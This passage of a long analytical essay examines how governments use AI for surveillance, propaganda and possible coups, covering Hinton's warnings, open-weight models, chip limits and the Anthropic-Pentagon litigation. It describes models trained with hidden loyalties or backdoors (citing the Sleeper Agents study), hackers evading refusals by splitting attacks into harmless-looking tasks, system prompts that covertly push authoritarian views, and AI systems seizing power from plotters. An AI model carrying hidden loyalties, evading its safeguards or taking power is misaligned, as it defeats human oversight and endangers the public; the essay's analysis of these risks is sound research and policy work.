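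FPRI's *Don't Blame China for the Rise of Digital Authoritarianism in Africa* (2021) asked for case-by-case evidence that Chinese technology was causing repression. The Huawei research provides evidence of an average effect but cannot show what happened in any one country. Costa Rica was among the largest recipients. In 2020 its president had to disband a unit that had been collecting confidential personal data, and prosecutors raided presidential offices.

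Together, these studies give fair evidence that surveillance technology helps existing autocrats repress their opponents, but much less evidence that it turns working democracies into autocracies. An aspiring autocrat in a democracy would have to use AI to get past the courts, prosecutors and soldiers who could stop them.

### Could AI enable a coup?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power, including in an established democracy. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Filan (2025) began by discussing with Davidson how people stage coups without AI. This comparison matters because the argument is about which helpers a plotter would no longer need with AI.

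Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. In one, a head of state openly replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the leader personally. The leader could present the change as modernisation or as a response to an emergency.

AI systems could also have secret loyalties. For example, someone at an AI company could train a model to serve them while behaving normally in every test. If that model then helps build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, until systems with the same hidden loyalty are running parts of the army.

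The remaining possibility is that a few people at a leading company or in a government have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. They could run many thousands of copies at once, which would give them the equivalent of a large expert staff that nobody outside the group knew about.

All three depend on AI being able to do what a coup requires. AI agents can already break into computer networks with little human help, but the autonomous weapons now in use cannot occupy a parliament or guard prisoners, so for some years a plotter would still need people for that. But if Singh is right that soldiers join the side they expect to win, a plotter may not need many. Well before AI could replace infantry, it could help hackers cut the defence ministry's communications and send out convincing fake orders, which might persuade most of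 the army that the coup had already succeeded.

The argument also assumes that AI systems would obey. But models can refuse orders, as Claude did with some of the surveillance work that governments asked it to do. However, copies of one model share the same training, unlike soldiers, who each judge an order separately. If a plotter finds wording that gets past one copy, it will probably get past most of them. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) found that a simple authoritarian instruction made 15 of 17 models give more authoritarian answers. The test did not measure whether the models would carry out an illegal order.

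Shared training could also work against a plotter. If developers managed to train a military AI system to refuse unlawful orders reliably, every copy would refuse, and no human army has ever been that dependable. If machines had surrounded South Korea's National Assembly in 2024, the result would have depended on whether their designers, months or years earlier, had made them obey the president unconditionally or only within the law. The government that buys the machines has a large say in that choice.

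Experiments offer some support for the idea that AI systems could be given secret loyalties. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But a loyalty is harder to build than a reaction to a date, because it would have to guide the system correctly in situations its maker had never imagined, without showing up in any test. In 2025, Grok began inserting claims about South Africa into unrelated conversations, and users noticed almost at once. xAI said the cause was an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. A careful plotter would hide such interference better, though nobody knows how much better.

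Exclusive access to advanced AI gives a group a decisive advantage only if the group is well ahead of its competitors. If they are a few months behind, the group has a few months to act, and it must do so without its own engineers raising the alarm. A longer lead would be much more dangerous, especially if the AI were speeding up its own development.

Open personal loyalty seems the most plausible of the three, because an elected president already commands the army and could start replacing soldiers with machines without a conspiracy. It is also the easiest for a parliament to notice. No known coup has relied on AI in any of these ways, so the argument remains a prediction about systems that are more capable and more widely used by governments than today's.

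A comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong forum post about the argument, points out a danger to the plotters. Someone who seizes power with AI has to trust it and cannot easily use people to control it. If the AI systems had their own aims, the coup would give them an excellent chance to take power for themselves. Hinton similarly claims that a bad actor may lose control of an AI system. A cautious plotter might therefore keep some human soldiers.

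### Does AI leave rulers better informed?

Frightened people tell a ruler what the ruler wants to hear. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI may make this problem worse, even though it can process millions of messages without relying on officials who fear for their careers. A model trained on what people say under censorship learns from distorted data, and the ruler may trust its conclusions more because they appear objective.

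Suppose 60 per cent of a city's people support the ruler and 40 per cent are opposed. Half of the supporters post about politics, but only one opponent in 20 dares to. For every 100 people, the model's data include 30 friendly posts and 2 hostile ones, so it estimates opposition at about 6 per cent. Collecting ten times as many posts would not help, because most opponents would still be silent. Harsher punishments would make the estimate worse, even though they would seem to the ruler to be working. These numbers are invented too, but the same problem leads models trained on state-controlled media to give more favourable answers about the government.

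Protests can warn rulers about problems that officials hide. Beraja and colleagues mention an argument that news of local unrest helps China's central government learn what is happening in the provinces. If facial recognition stops people from protesting against a corrupt mayor, Beijing may not hear about the mayor until the anger has spread to other cities.

Some kinds of surveillance avoid this difficulty. A camera that records who attended a meeting does not depend on anyone's honesty, and people are usually franker in private messages than in public posts. A ruler could also keep an uncensored model for private use, but an official would have to present its findings and might still leave out the worst of them. Better information also doesn't help a ruler who is unwilling to act on it. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, reported widespread discontent in 1989, and the leadership largely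 ignored the reports.

The information problem therefore weakens autocrats, but it can also endanger other people. Vladimir Putin, for example, appears to have expected a quick victory when he invaded Ukraine in 2022. Farrell, Newman and Wallace similarly concluded that AI could make dictators more dangerous by misleading them.

### Old threats and new dependencies

Autocracies have lasted for decades without AI. The Soviet Communist Party ruled for more than 70 years, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948. The survival of a government that uses AI is therefore not good evidence that AI is keeping it in power. Extensive surveillance does not guarantee survival either. The East German government fell even though the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff, as well as informers, in a country of some 16 million people.

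Coups have been a greater danger to most autocrats than protest. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed 32. Rulers have traditionally protected themselves by sharing power with influential insiders, a strategy that Sania and colleagues include in their survey of research on authoritarianism. Face recognition in the streets does little to protect a ruler from a disloyal general, though software that reads the general's messages might do more. The system built for Mali's intelligence service was designed to infer secret meetings. Popular protest has become a larger threat to autocrats since the Cold War, so the Chinese results may matter more than Svolik's count suggests.

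Opponents can use AI as well. In 2020 Andrew Maximov, a Belarusian software developer living in the United States, published a video demonstrating how AI could identify masked riot police. Officers have more reason to refuse an order if their neighbours will learn what they did. But President Alexander Lukashenko stayed in power despite the protests. Protesters could only shame the officers they identified, whereas the police could make arrests. A language model gives dissidents a capable assistant but not prisons or access to the phone network, so AI helps them most in work that needs neither, such as hacking, publicity and organising from abroad.

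A ruler who relies on AI also relies on the people who build and run it. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that Ugandan police could not get into the messages of Bobi Wine, an opposition politician, until Huawei technicians helped them. Huawei denied the report. If it was right, President Yoweri Museveni's security services depended on a foreign company's employees for an important operation. Few people can do such work, so each of them has more power to bargain, leak or sabotage than an ordinary police officer.

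Depending on a small group of specialists can be dangerous for a ruler. In June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of the Wagner Group, sent his mercenaries towards Moscow, and they met little resistance before he called them back. An engineer who controlled the software for a country's drones could pose a similar threat without needing thousands of armed followers.

Rulers can reduce this risk by paying a few hundred engineers very well, watching them closely and dividing the work so that nobody controls the whole system. They can also insist on software that runs on their own machines, as Mali's surveillance platform does, so that no foreign company can turn it off. While a crackdown stops when soldiers go home, software keeps running after an engineer resigns, at least until it needs repairs. Engineers therefore have their best chance to refuse before the system is finished, when they may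 not know what the government will use it for.

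## How does Hinton's argument compare with the concern about surveillance and propaganda?

Most of the rulers and officials described so far use AI to do work they have already planned. Hinton's argument is about a leader who also leaves much of the planning to the AI.

The concern about surveillance and propaganda is that people will use AI to watch and persuade other people. Officials decide whom to watch or what message to spread, and AI systems do the reading, matching and writing. In Hinton's argument, a leader gives a capable AI system an aim, such as winning a war, and lets it find the means. Both are misuse, because a person supplies the harmful aim. Hinton then adds a separate risk, takeover, in which the system also acts against the leader.

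The two concerns differ in how much people delegate to AI. A government that asks a model for 500 slogans is using it as a tool, whereas Hinton describes something like a government telling a team of agents to win an election and letting them choose between slogans, forged documents and hacked emails. His example of manipulating voters could therefore belong to either concern. Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, quotes him making a similar distinction, calling agents, which act in the world, "a lot more worrisome" than AI systems that only make suggestions.

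### How capable the AI has to be

Surveillance and propaganda do not require advanced AI. Police in Xinjiang detained people based on simple rules, and the Russian-linked site DC Weekly more than doubled its output after it started using a language model in 2023. Axios points out that none of the surveillance operations Anthropic exposed in September 2026 used the company's most powerful models.

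A system needs much more ability to work out for itself how to achieve a large aim. It has to make a plan, notice when the plan is failing and change it, perhaps for months, in situations nobody prepared it for. A leader could give such an aim to a weaker system, but the campaign would probably fail.

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports tests of the same models on finding people and designing weapons. In one test, the models estimated where 1,697 people lived from a week of each person's old Twitter posts. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a median error of 20.1 kilometres. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, was nearly as good, at 26.4 kilometres. In another test, the models wrote software to steer a simulated drone into a parked, brightly coloured car. The best model's software hit the car in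 80 per cent of launches and Kimi K3's in 15 per cent. When the car moved at road speed, the hit rates were 47 and 1.6 per cent.

A government limited to downloadable models would therefore lose little in the first task and a lot in the second. But advanced models do improve some kinds of surveillance. When the models had to work out where a photograph was taken, Mythos Preview's median error was about a tenth of Kimi K3's. The drone test was only a simulation, and writing guidance software is a far smaller job than winning a war.

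### The two concerns side by side

| | Surveillance and propaganda | Hinton's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the aim? | Officials, who usually choose the targets or messages too | A leader |
| How much do people delegate? | Reading, matching, writing and some recommendations | Most of the choice of means |
| How capable must the AI be? | Existing models are enough, and often older software | Able to plan and adapt over a long period |
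| How strong is the evidence? | Strong that governments do it, weaker on the effects | Strong for hacking, very limited for wars and elections |
| How large and reversible is the harm? | Affects many people now; a later government can undo some of it | Could include war, with deaths that nobody can undo |
| Which remedies fit? | Limits on data and police powers, independent courts, a free press | Human approval of grave actions, limits on access to capable models, agreements between countries |

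The evidence differs partly because surveillance is already causing harm. Journalists can interview people whom Moscow's police detained after face recognition identified them, whereas no leader is known to have delegated the planning of a war to an AI system. Hinton's prediction may still be right, but the case for acting on surveillance doesn't depend on a forecast.

The effects of surveillance are only partly reversible. Amsterdam could dismantle its fraud software, and a new government can delete files and release prisoners, but it cannot restore the years they lost. Surveillance may also prevent a new government from taking office. Deschamps, in *Surveillance risks posed by AI among the technology’s most urgent problems*, reports Hinton's view that people will have few protections against some authoritarian regimes, because even supreme courts cannot always counter their power.

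Suppose that surveillance ruins 10,000 lives a year and that a war delegated to AI would ruin a million. If the chance of such a war is 1 per cent a year, its expected harm is also 10,000 lives a year (0.01 × 1,000,000). At 5 per cent, the expected harm from war is five times that from surveillance, and at 0.1 per cent it is a tenth. These numbers are invented. Nobody can estimate the real chance of war that precisely, so people who agree on all the documented facts can still disagree about which concern is greater.

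The remedies differ mainly because surveillance and propaganda need less capable AI than the misuse Hinton describes. Keeping the most capable models from a government does little to prevent surveillance. Jacob Klein of Anthropic told Axios that some users had moved to openly available models when the company's safeguards became too much trouble. Warrant rules apply whatever software the police use, though they work only where judges are independent. Limits on access do more to prevent the misuse Hinton describes, at least until open-weight models catch up with the most capable ones.

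Making AI more obedient reduces the risk of loss of control but also helps bad actors. Hinton objects to talk of aligning AI with human values because people's values conflict, as when they disagree about bombing urban areas to kill a terrorist. He hopes instead to build AI that cares about people as a mother cares about her baby. Such an AI would restrain a warlike leader only if it also cared about the enemy's people, and that leader would have little reason to want one that did.

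Hinton told Zhao that countries would cooperate against AI takeover and AI-designed viruses, because none of them wants either, but not on cyberattacks, fake videos or autonomous weapons, where their interests conflict. Domestic surveillance fits neither group, because a parliament can restrict its own police without any other country's agreement. This makes surveillance easier to address than those threats in a working democracy. It may be harder to address where parliament obeys the ruler, since other governments have little reason to intervene.

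### Four hard cases

The Mali dossier system is a surveillance tool. A language model writes the dossiers, but people choose whom to look up and what to do with the result. The platform's other features are less clear-cut, because software that flags users of encryption and infers secret meetings can single out people no officer had asked about. But the software does not choose the service's goals or how to act against anyone. The case also shows that building a system can take more capable AI than running it, since Claude did most of the engineering and a local model does the daily work.

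The Russian espionage group's self-revising tools also belong with surveillance by subject, since the group was spying on ministries. They are closer to Hinton's argument in terms of delegation, because the agents had the aim of getting past security products and chose for themselves how to change the tools. But that aim was narrow, and people still chose whom to spy on. Anthropic adds that scheduled jobs renewed the group's stolen access and collected victims' files with no human involvement. This is automation rather than delegation, because a program that repeats a fixed job makes no choices.

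When people use a drone that picks its own target, they leave a grave decision to simple software. In the Zaporizhzhia strike, people chose the petrol station and left the drone to find something there to hit. Neither column of the table describes this well. Hinton expects leaders to delegate because a clever system will find better means than they could, but armies are doing it because jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Judging a weapon requires asking which decisions people gave up as well as how many. Anthropic similarly describes autonomy and harm in hacking as "separate axes", and people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins in its report.

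The Chinese chatbots that refuse political questions or repeat the official line are instruments, because the state sets the limits and the companies build them in. Yet the chatbots choose their own words, and no official checks each answer before the user reads it. A government would be delegating the means as well if it told a chatbot to make every user more loyal and let it work out how. The American experiment with a covertly persuasive assistant came close to this, since the assistant chose when and how to argue, but opinions hardly changed. Even a system with wide discretion can achieve very little if it is not good at the task or gets few chances to try.

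### When agents take over surveillance and propaganda

The two concerns will be harder to tell apart as officials hand more of this work to agents. The operator of the United Arab Emirates' campaign gave a Claude-based persona called "Deadshot" the same file of standing instructions in hundreds of sessions. The file described a mission to "dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally", an aim as broad as any in Hinton's examples. The file kept the persona's output consistent, but the operator still ran the campaign and managed its five separate lines of work.

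The operators working in the interest of the Mojahedin, the exiled Iranian movement, delegated more of the routine work to AI. They shared an agent whose long-term memory files listed approved sources, banned words and ways to avoid detection. According to Anthropic, this let the agent keep producing content without a person directing each session, though a committee still reviewed material.

Surveillance is moving in the same direction. An Iran-linked operator used Claude to run a program that profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora, but the operator supplied the original list of targets. The user at a Chinese police academy delegated a more serious judgement, about means, because Claude's guidance on the "control" of ten citizens was advice on what the state should do to each of them.

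A security office could move gradually from using an AI agent as a tool to giving it a goal, as in Hinton's version, perhaps without anyone noticing the change. It might first ask the agent to summarise posts about a factory closure, and later to name the people most likely to organise a protest. If it then told the agent to prevent the protest, the agent could recommend paying the workers, spread a false date for the march or send the organisers' names to the police.

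This could happen sooner in repression than in propaganda. As in hacking, the office can soon tell whether an agent has succeeded, because it can see whether the protest takes place.

### How Hinton ranks the risks

Hinton uses at least two rankings, which can make his statements look inconsistent. When he ranks risks by urgency, misuse comes first. Deschamps reports that at the Collision conference in June 2024, Hinton said he had talked most about the existential threat, "but that's not the most urgent part". He then named surveillance as a concern. In December 2025 he told Zhao that a government controlling AI "finds it very easy to suppress political dissent", and applied this to both the United States and China.

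Hinton concentrates on takeover because, when he decides what to talk about, he gives more weight to how poorly people understand a risk. In November, for example, he warned that people are creating "alien beings" that could threaten mankind, as Kennedy (2026) reports in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*.

Spending most of one's time on a less urgent risk isn't contradictory if others are already dealing with the urgent one. But Hinton may overestimate how well people understand misuse. Although almost everyone has heard of face recognition and fake news, few could say whether AI propaganda changes votes.

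### The dispute over priorities

Some critics think warnings about future AI draw attention away from people AI is harming now. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had left Google after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models, published a statement with three of the paper's co-authors. They argued that talk of hypothetical powerful AI obscured present harms, including the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. When CNN asked Hinton about Gebru that May, he replied that her concerns were less existentially serious than machines taking over, though that distinction may not matter much to someone imprisoned because of a surveillance system.

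Other critics question the idea of superintelligence. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites researchers, including Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who dispute the motives behind claims about artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) and the claims' scientific standing. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace the debate to 1990s science fiction about machines that rapidly become superintelligent and acquire their own goals. That origin does not make the idea false. Their doubt that AI will produce a bureaucracy without people is more relevant here, because a leader who wanted agents to run a whole campaign would need something like one.

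These objections are stronger against Hinton's warnings about takeover than against his argument about bad actors, which is also about powerful people using AI to harm others. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of takeover crowds out other concerns. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about it but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. The experiments measured public opinion, so they don't show whether governments and funders, who have limited time and money, neglect one problem to work on the other.

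Other researchers reject the choice between present and future. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2019 that researchers focused on the present and those focused on the future had common ground and should work together. A year later, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone pointed out that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up several questions, including how advanced the AI is, how certain the harm is and how extreme it would be. Their point applies here because a surveillance system can use old software and still entrench a dictatorship for decades, while an advanced agent might only steal some emails.

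The two concerns share some causes. Secrecy keeps the public from learning what a police database contains or how a weapon chooses targets, and rivalry gives governments a reason to adopt both quickly. Outside inspection and protection for whistleblowers would therefore help with each concern. Priorities can still conflict, because an expert who spends a year testing advanced models for dangerous abilities cannot spend that year examining a police force's use of face recognition.

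Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think both sides often pay too little attention to institutions. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. They think many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics wrongly assume that superintelligence would transform society whatever institutions did. Two of the three developed an earlier version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compared AI with electricity and the internet.

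Hinton is closer to this position than his warnings about superintelligence suggest. When Zhao asked whether a few giant companies controlling AI would create a technological dictatorship, Hinton put more of the blame on the political system those companies operate in.

The evidence on misuse partly supports Kapoor and colleagues. Chinese police are still at an early stage of adding language models to their surveillance systems, though they have had access to capable models for some time. But the free hacking tool ARTEX spread within weeks, because a small group can adopt such a tool without reorganising anything. Institutions may slow a ministry or an army far more than they slow a few people with a clear task.

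Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose answers are easy to check and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This would help explain why states have delegated so much hacking to AI, since its results are quick to check, but are not known to have delegated a war. If agents become good at open-ended work, that obstacle to Hinton's scenario will disappear, though commanders may still be reluctant to give up control.

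Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want to make resilience central to managing the risks. Resilience is a society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. It works even against attackers nobody has identified, and it can reduce the harm from both simple tools and advanced agents. Its value depends on whom a society's institutions serve. Independent courts and a free press make a democracy harder to manipulate, but more resilient institutions may also make a dictatorship harder to remove.

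## Can misuse by governments be prevented?

Resilience limits the harm from misuse, while Hinton's fourth premise is about stopping bad actors from misusing AI at all. In 2023 he said it was hard to see how to do this, but he didn't say it was impossible. A government that wants to misuse AI needs a capable model and the chips to run it. Others can try to withhold both, but a government, unlike criminals, can change the rules.

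### Closing accounts

A company that runs its model as an online service can ban users it catches misusing the model. Bans work best before a project is finished. When Anthropic banned an account that it linked to the surveillance vendor S2T, the user had a pilot platform and more than 255 fake social media accounts, apparently for later use.

A ban by one company can also lead to a ban by another. Anthropic found the Kenyan campaign that praised a minister because OpenAI had shared a tip about a repeat offender on OpenAI's service. OpenAI's earlier action seems not to have kept the offender away for long.

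Bans achieve much less once a system is running. By Anthropic's account, the Malian government's surveillance platform already ran on local models before the ban, so the intelligence service lost engineering help but kept the platform. Repairs and new features may now take longer. Axios reports that the government "ultimately" deployed the platform with other models, which makes it sound as if officials switched after the ban.

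A ban also works only if the AI company can tell who is using the account. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters stole a company's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. State hackers could use stolen keys in the same way.

Some users have switched to open-weight models to avoid a company's safeguards, and the company's investigators can no longer read what those users type.

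### Refusals

A model can refuse a harmful request before any investigator has noticed the user. In the best-known example, reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the campaign went ahead without its help.

Refusals also depend on the model recognising what a request is for. The Chinese hackers of 2025 avoided refusals by splitting each attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards were inconsistent even when the purpose was clear. Claude at first refused the Chinese police academy user who wanted a "stability maintenance" report, but in a related case it complied over many sessions.

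A government that runs its own AI service can use a simpler method, the system prompt. This is a set of standing instructions that any operator can give a model, which the model receives before anything a user types. In June 2026 Einwiller and colleagues published AuAu, a benchmark that tests, among other things, how an authoritarian system prompt affects a model's answers.

They first tested 17 models from China, the European Union, Russia and the United States without such a prompt. The models responded to statements from 15 questionnaires that measure authoritarian attitudes in people, such as the claim that a country needs law and order more than civil rights. They also chose how to act in 120 invented situations and completed 1,000 realistic writing tasks on political issues. Answers counted as authoritarian if they supported harming people with an authority's approval, submitting to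 authority, or keeping strictly to traditional norms.

When the models discussed the questionnaire statements in their own words, their rate of authoritarian answers ranged from 15.1 per cent for YandexGPT 5 to 79.0 per cent for GigaChat. Both models are Russian, and country of origin did not predict a model's score. On the realistic writing tasks, no model scored above 7.7 per cent.

The questionnaire scores are imprecise because other language models judged the answers, detecting only 38 per cent of the authoritarian ones and wrongly flagging 3 per cent of the rest. Einwiller and colleagues corrected for this with the formula p = (f − 0.03) / (0.38 − 0.03), where f is the share of answers flagged and p is the estimated true share. For example, a flagged share of 10 per cent gives an estimate of 20 per cent. The correction magnifies small errors, so GigaChat's true rate could be anywhere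 between about 52 and 100 per cent.

The researchers then used a system prompt that told the models to promote authoritarian views secretly. Fifteen of the 17 became much more authoritarian, and Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 changed the most. Most of the 15 had disagreed with the authoritarian statements on average and now agreed with them. Responses to the realistic writing tasks also became far more authoritarian. Of the other two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused outright, while YandexGPT 5 answered much as before, which the researchers could not explain.

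So developers can build a model that resists such an instruction, though most have not. But the benchmark only measures the opinions a model expresses. A security service mostly needs other kinds of help, such as programming, and those requests contain no authoritarian opinion for the model to reject.

### The dispute over open-weight models

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further until it stops refusing harmful requests. Buntz (2024) reports in *The Godfather of AI weighs in on engineering controls for superintelligent AI* that this is one reason Hinton opposes publishing the weights of large models, a practice he called "crazy" in a 2024 talk. Training such a model can cost more than $100 million, far more than most criminal groups could pay. If a developer publishes the weights, criminals can adapt the model for a small fraction of that cost and use it for cyberattacks.

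Yann LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta when it published the weights of its Llama models. He has argued that if only a few companies controlled the most capable AI, they would control much of what people see and read, whereas open models let every country build its own systems. He also expects defenders to have more and better AI than attackers, so that good uses would defeat bad ones.

The hacking cases do not fully support either position. The Chinese hackers of 2025 and the Russian hackers of 2026 were able to use Claude even though its weights were private, but keeping the weights private let Anthropic see what they were doing and cut them off. By late 2026 other attackers were combining ARTEX, the free tool for running agents, with cheap open-weight models, much as Hinton had feared. The group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used DeepSeek, whose developer publishes its weights.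 The group may have used DeepSeek's paid service instead of a downloaded copy, but either way no American company could have cut off its access.

Hinton's point about cost applies to poor governments as well as to criminals. Mali's intelligence service could hardly have trained a language model itself, so the one that writes its dossiers was presumably released by somebody else. The point applies much less to China, whose companies train some of the most capable open-weight models and would not be bound by an American ban on publishing weights.

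LeCun's claim about defence has some support, since AI is helping software companies find flaws in their own products before attackers do. But an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. If a ministry's AI system finds 49 of the 50 flaws in its network, an attacker's AI agents can keep searching for the last one at little expense.

The claim is weakest where a government watches its own people. A Malian journalist with an excellent AI system still has to make calls on one of three phone networks, all of which the state's platform covers. The intelligence service can use the same open models as the journalist, and it also has the call records, which the journalist lacks.

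LeCun's argument about power is stronger when the danger is a coup by a few people with exclusive access to advanced AI, because making capable models widely available reduces such a group's lead. The strongest point in Hinton's favor is that publishing a model's weights can't be undone, whereas a developer that withholds them can still publish them a year later, after defenders have prepared.

### Limits on chips

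Chips are easier to withhold than weights because somebody has to manufacture and ship them. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips, and of the equipment for making them, to China. It can do this because very few companies can produce either. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. A country with fewer chips can train fewer large models and run fewer copies of the ones it has.

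Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that it has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A training run that used all of Colossus 2 for three months would take about three and a half years at Horinger. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient.

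This compares individual sites, so it does not measure the gap between the two countries, and developers can spread training over several sites. It also does not show how much of the gap export limits caused, since Huawei would probably have trailed Nvidia without them. Buyers can get around the limits by smuggling chips or renting computing power in a third country, and Washington has at times loosened the rules as well as tightened them.

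A bigger weakness of chip limits is that running a trained model takes far less computing power than training one. Much of the misuse known so far, from propaganda to drones that pick their own targets, needs only cheap hardware. Chip limits therefore matter most for Hinton's scenario, in which a leader has a very advanced system and many copies of it. They also don't restrain the government that imposes them.

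### When the government is the customer

In 2026 the US government fell out with Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, over military use of the company's model, Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded terms that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not the ones on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

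On weapons, Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough and that mistakes could be grave. On surveillance, it argued that AI enables practices that existing law "was not written to address". For instance, American agencies can buy, often without a warrant, location records that phone apps have collected. Combining such records into a file on every citizen was once too much work, but AI could do it with little effort.

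Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the Pentagon's main argument when he told Anthropic that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. A commander under attack might not have time to call. The government's lawyer later told the appeals court that the company might add "new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer replied that if the department did not trust Claude, it could stop buying it.

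Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that a Pentagon spokesman denied that the department wanted to do either of the things Anthropic had ruled out, and pointed out that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal. If the denial is true, the two restrictions would have barely limited the Pentagon's plans, though it could still reasonably object to a company interpreting them. But "all lawful uses" is a weaker safeguard for weapons than for surveillance, because no American law bans autonomous weapons. A 2023 Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the department can rewrite it.

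On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise the Pentagon would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth banned military contractors from doing any business with the company. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the same time. Governments such as Mali's and America's can turn to another supplier when they lose one.

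### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from employees of OpenAI and Google, former military leaders and 149 former judges.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The law Hegseth cited defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found no evidence of such a risk. Anthropic cannot alter or shut down Claude once the Pentagon has installed it. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael was still negotiating and wrote to Anthropic that "we are very close here". Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She added that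 the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued against this decision for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. Thayer accepted that courts may review national security claims, but said the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty armed forces face when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

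On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington took a view closer to Thayer's, upholding a separate designation under a 2018 law by two votes to one. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation abroad. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not because of Anthropic's opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Newsday reported that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

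The two courts drew different conclusions from some of the same events. Lin noted that one set of refusals happened at a public health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. She also noted that the company had told the Pentagon it did not object to the overseas operation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse predicted that day that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Unless it does, the military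 and its contractors remain barred from using Claude.

Neither ruling found that the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. Anthropic might not have known about such use, because it could not see how the Pentagon used the model. It also had no technical means of enforcing the restrictions, which existed only in the contract. The restrictions could have worked only through people, such as an officer who saw a breach and reported it. If the appeals ruling stands, other suppliers will have less reason to ask for such terms.

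Congress could write both limits into law. This would cover every supplier and meet the Pentagon's objection to letting a company decide, but it would still require inspectors with access to secret programmes. Even without such a law, Anthropic was able to refuse, sue the government and win one of its two cases. In China, by contrast, the 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and companies have no independent court in which to challenge a demand.

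### Laws and agreements

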